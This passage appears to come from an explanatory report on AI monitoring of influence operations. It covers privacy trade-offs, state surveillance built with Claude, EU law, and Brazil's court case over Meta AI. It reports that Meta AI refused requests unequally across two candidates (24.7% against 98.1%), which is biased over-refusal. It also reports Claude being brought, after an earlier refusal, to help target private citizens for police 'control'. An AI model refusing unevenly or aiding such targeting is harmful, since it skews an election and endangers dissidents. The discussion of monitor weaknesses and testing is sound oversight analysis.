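Monitoring also depends on keeping old records. LKM, the French agency with the fake news sites, was active for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic banned it. If a provider deleted every conversation after 30 days, its investigators would see only the last month of such an operation. Searching a provider's logs for a suspicious post, as Goldstein and Lohn proposed, requires keeping everyone's conversations, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

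Anthropic also shares some of this information with authorities and other firms "where appropriate", so a false alarm at one company could affect how another treats the user.

### Ways to read less

A company can leave names and other identifying details out of its automated summaries and show its staff only groups of summaries that cover many accounts. The software still reads every word, but an analyst can see, for example, that people are asking for batches of political tweets without seeing who they are.

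These privacy protections would remove details that investigators used to solve earlier cases. A summary would probably omit the rare Japanese hashtag that led OpenAI to the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The Kenyan operator used a single account, so a rule that hid groups of fewer than 20 accounts would hide that operation. The Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts would be visible, but without log-in or payment records they could look like 29 unrelated customers.

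A company can also forbid its staff to open a conversation until a monitor has flagged it. This rule protects more privacy when the monitor has a lower false positive rate. On the imaginary platform with 10 million accounts, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would still let staff read the conversations of 99,900 innocent people.

The rule would also make it harder to learn what the monitor misses, because staff could no longer check a random sample of unflagged accounts. The company could plant test accounts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram channels. These would invade nobody's privacy, but they would measure the monitor's recall only for the kinds of campaign staff can imagine.

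Scoring posts on the user's own device, which Schroeder and colleagues suggest for their AI shields, could keep a person's reading habits away from the platform. But a phone has only the posts its owner sees. If those come from a random one in 100 accounts, the phone will receive posts from about three accounts in a 300-account campaign, and can compare about one in 10,000 of the account pairs that a network method would. It would therefore be poor at detecting coordination, though it could still recognise a threat or a known scam, since small trained models do well on such tasks. Campaign operators could also obtain the model, as any user could, and would then find its weaknesses more easily.

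A reasonable compromise is to search summaries that leave out names, open named records only for a suspicious group, and log every staff member who looks. This would miss some small operations, but far fewer innocent people would have their conversations read.

### The same tools in a police state

A monitor collects posts, scores them against a policy and sends the highest-scoring ones to someone with power over the people who wrote them. A government can use the same process against dissidents by changing the policy.

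In one of the Chinese cases that Anthropic describes, Claude scored posts and news articles by political sensitivity and wrote briefings for officials. The operation, probably run by a government contractor, processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign articles a day. In another case, a user linked to a police academy got Claude to help single out ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which can mean stopping people from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. In the same group of cases, a local state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

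Two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts. One of them analysed the social connections in 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. These accounts belonged to real people, but the method was similar to those researchers use to find networks of bots. Both units supplied information to a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

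In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed that requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. This shows that the people who control surveillance software can remove a safeguard that exists only in the software.

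Anthropic banned the accounts in all these cases, but the ban did not affect the Malian platform, which runs on local models. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen other banned or obstructed users move to open-source models. He also said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

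Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for the software behind the surveillance. Code that collects and sorts posts can look much the same whether a moderator or a secret police force will use it. Anthropic discovered the intended use by investigating its customers. Stricter privacy for those customers might have protected the Malian consultant but left millions of phone users less protected.

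### Conditions for a government's own agents

Democratic governments that used AI agents to answer propaganda would face a related danger. To limit it, Schroeder and colleagues require independent oversight, criteria that the public can audit, and a clear label and watermark on every message. Without oversight, a ministry could decide for itself which of its critics were manipulators. Public criteria would make it harder to treat a teachers' union's hashtag as a hostile campaign. Labels would stop the government from posing as its own citizens. Anthropic linked a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The network's internal reports described its "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset", and honest labels would have removed that appearance of independence.

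Schroeder and colleagues say that defensive agents should intervene only where somebody has detected and verified manipulation, but they also suggest using them to prepare communities before a campaign takes hold. Before a campaign begins there is little to verify, so a government could justify deploying the agents before every election by predicting manipulation by its opponents. Requiring verification first is safer, although later warnings may do less good.

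The article notes that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative information, so the people who write the rules may have reasons to exempt themselves. It calls for safeguards that cover parties, campaigns, officeholders and their contractors. It also proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academics, campaign groups and international institutions that would publish verified reports of incidents, so that regulators could act on evidence they had not gathered themselves.

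### Should the law require monitoring?

The main argument for government mandates is that platforms have little incentive to remove accounts that raise engagement. Suppose fake accounts generate 3% of a site's ad views. If advertisers cannot tell these views from real ones, removing the accounts could cost the site up to 3% of its ad revenue, while a rival that did nothing would lose none. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to act if fake accounts start driving real users away, but only enough to keep engagement high and the site stable. Companies may also hesitate to offend powerful politicians who benefit from the fake accounts.

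The case against mandates is that governments fail too. They could punish platforms selectively, or write rules that suit large companies but exclude decentralised networks, which have no single operator to do the scanning.

A duty to catch operations can also encourage wrongful bans. On the imaginary platform, switching from the detector with 50% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate to the one with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 4,500 more operation accounts but flag 98,901 more innocent ones. A platform fined only for the operations it missed would have a reason to switch.

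Some of the remedies Schroeder and colleagues propose avoid this problem by changing what platforms earn. Platforms would make no money from content spread by malicious swarms, would discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and would publish audited figures for bot traffic. Platforms would still need a way to identify fakes, but an error would usually reduce someone's income or reach rather than close their account.

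### What European law demands

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, limits what governments can demand and requires platforms to explain what they do. The table summarises the parts most relevant to AI monitors.

| Subject | What the Act says | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General monitoring (Article 8) | Authorities may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post or to look for signs of illegal activity | Platforms may still monitor voluntarily |
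| Error rates (Articles 15 and 42) | Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and its possible rate of error; the largest must do so for each official EU language | The Act itself gives no formula for the error rate |
| Reasons (Article 17) | A user whose post or account a platform restricts must get a specific explanation, including any use of automation | Deceptive bulk advertising is exempt |
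| Appeals (Article 20) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and automation alone may not decide them | The Act sets no minimum time for a person to spend on a case |
| Researchers' access (Article 40) | Vetted researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms to study risks to society | A platform can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security |

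The missing formula matters because the error rate depends heavily on how a company calculates it. Suppose a platform has a billion harmless posts and its software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 10,000 of the affected users appeal and win, successful appeals are 1% of removals, all wrongful removals are 10% of removals, and wrongful removals are 0.01% of harmless posts. The breakdown by language is more useful, because it can reveal the kind of harm that Meta's averages may hide. But it covers only official EU languages, so it would not help users who write in Sinhala or Tamil.

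The rule on appeals should have protected Camille Hanson, the teacher in Portugal who lost her appeal against a wrongful ban. The Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. Having a person sign off on an appeal decision would not guarantee a fair hearing. A reviewer who handles 200 appeals an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find the software's mistake.

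Article 8 might also prevent EU governments from ordering the constant scanning that Schroeder and colleagues propose. However, the Act requires the largest platforms to examine whether fake or automated accounts add to risks such as harm to elections. A platform may decide that scanning is the best way to reduce those risks.

DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* explains that platforms carry out these assessments themselves and publish them every year, and that independent auditors then check them. It warns that American companies may have less reason to comply now that the Trump administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines them. If that threat deters enforcement, the right to an explanation will be of little use.

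### Brazil's court asks for an explanation

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court tried to enforce such duties during a presidential runoff. After Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, the court issued 17 orders in October 2026, listed in its ruling, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). Meta had to have people review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts, finish investigating 255 allegedly fake profiles and check the labels on 1,204 posts. It also had to apply the same criteria to both candidates in its chatbot, Meta AI, and explain the chatbot's filters. Meta AI is separate from the company's moderation system, but a court could seek the same kind of explanation for a monitor.

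Executive Digest's *Meta diz à Justiça Eleitoral do Brasil ter aperfeiçoado filtros de IA* (2026) reports that on 15 October Meta told the president of Brazil's electoral court that it had improved its AI filters. Wallace reports that electoral prosecutors said Meta had still not fully explained how the tool treated content about each candidate.

Meta's own data eventually showed that, before the corrections, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other. It was therefore about 40 times as likely to fulfil a request about the first. Users may have asked for more offensive pictures of one man, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The court learned more from these two figures than from Meta's general statements that it treated the candidates equally, and nobody had to inspect the model to obtain the figures.

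On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, or about $1.3 million. The judges objected that Meta had complied late and incompletely, and had supplied information in a foreign language, as aggregate data or in generic statements. About a fifth of the records in Meta's report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. The court did not find that Meta had tried to help either candidate. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze said such a finding would need compelling evidence of intent from full proceedings (Hughes, 2026, *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*). Meta again denied any political bias.

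The judges could demand figures that no journalist or researcher could have obtained. But the fast procedure for election cases did not allow for technical experts, so the judges had to rely on documents, many of them Meta's. The decision also came more than two weeks after the vote. Meta reported revenue of $201 billion for the previous year, so the fine equals about three and a half minutes of its revenue.

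People without a presidential campaign behind them have less success. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes journalists who lost their accounts and could reach only an automated assistant. Luã Cruz, litigation director of the group CTRL+Z, told the magazine that Meta often obeys orders to restore accounts only after higher courts step in and fines make ignoring the orders too expensive. Cruz's group is involved in such disputes, so this is one side's account, but the electoral court also found that Meta had complied late.

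### What outsiders can check today

Outside Europe, independent checks depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) examined Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the American midterm elections. All of them had built AI into their services, in some cases only months before the vote. The platforms had disclosed little about how these systems work, how they test them or how far the systems have replaced human oversight. Researchers had almost no access, and in the United States platforms grant any access voluntarily.

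Brazil requires every provider with more than 5 million monthly users there to file an election compliance plan with the electoral court, according to The Brazilian Report. The plan describes what a company intends to do, which is easier to document than how well its monitors work.

Meta has also created an Oversight Board to review its moderation. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê de supervisão da Meta critica 'falhas recorrentes' na moderação* (2026) reports that the board criticised "recurring failures" in Meta's handling of election content in Brazil and the United States and called for transparency and consistent rules. The board seems to have some independence, but its call for transparency suggests that it lacks information it wants.

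Outsiders can test a monitor without permission by submitting material they already know to be harmful or harmless. Amnesty International (2026) submitted 15 Portuguese-language advertisements to Facebook before Brazil's October election and made sure none went live. Facebook's checks missed more than half of those that contained election disinformation. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but the test was too small to measure the miss rate precisely. If all 15 advertisements had contained disinformation and eight had passed, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%.

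Researchers can also create accounts that behave like different kinds of user and compare what a platform shows them. The Brazilian Report describes a study with 323 automated TikTok accounts during the 2024 American presidential race. Accounts set up to look Republican received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than those set up to look Democratic. That study examined recommendations, but the same approach could test a moderation system. For instance, researchers could post matched comments about two candidates and record which ones disappear. Such tests reveal differences in treatment but not their cause, and the platform's detectors may remove the test accounts as fakes.

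Neither method can measure how many real operations a monitor misses. To measure this, researchers, too, would need a random sample of unflagged accounts, nearly all of which belong to innocent people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers narrowly defined data in a protected environment. This would let them check the monitor while limiting how much more of those people's data strangers can read.
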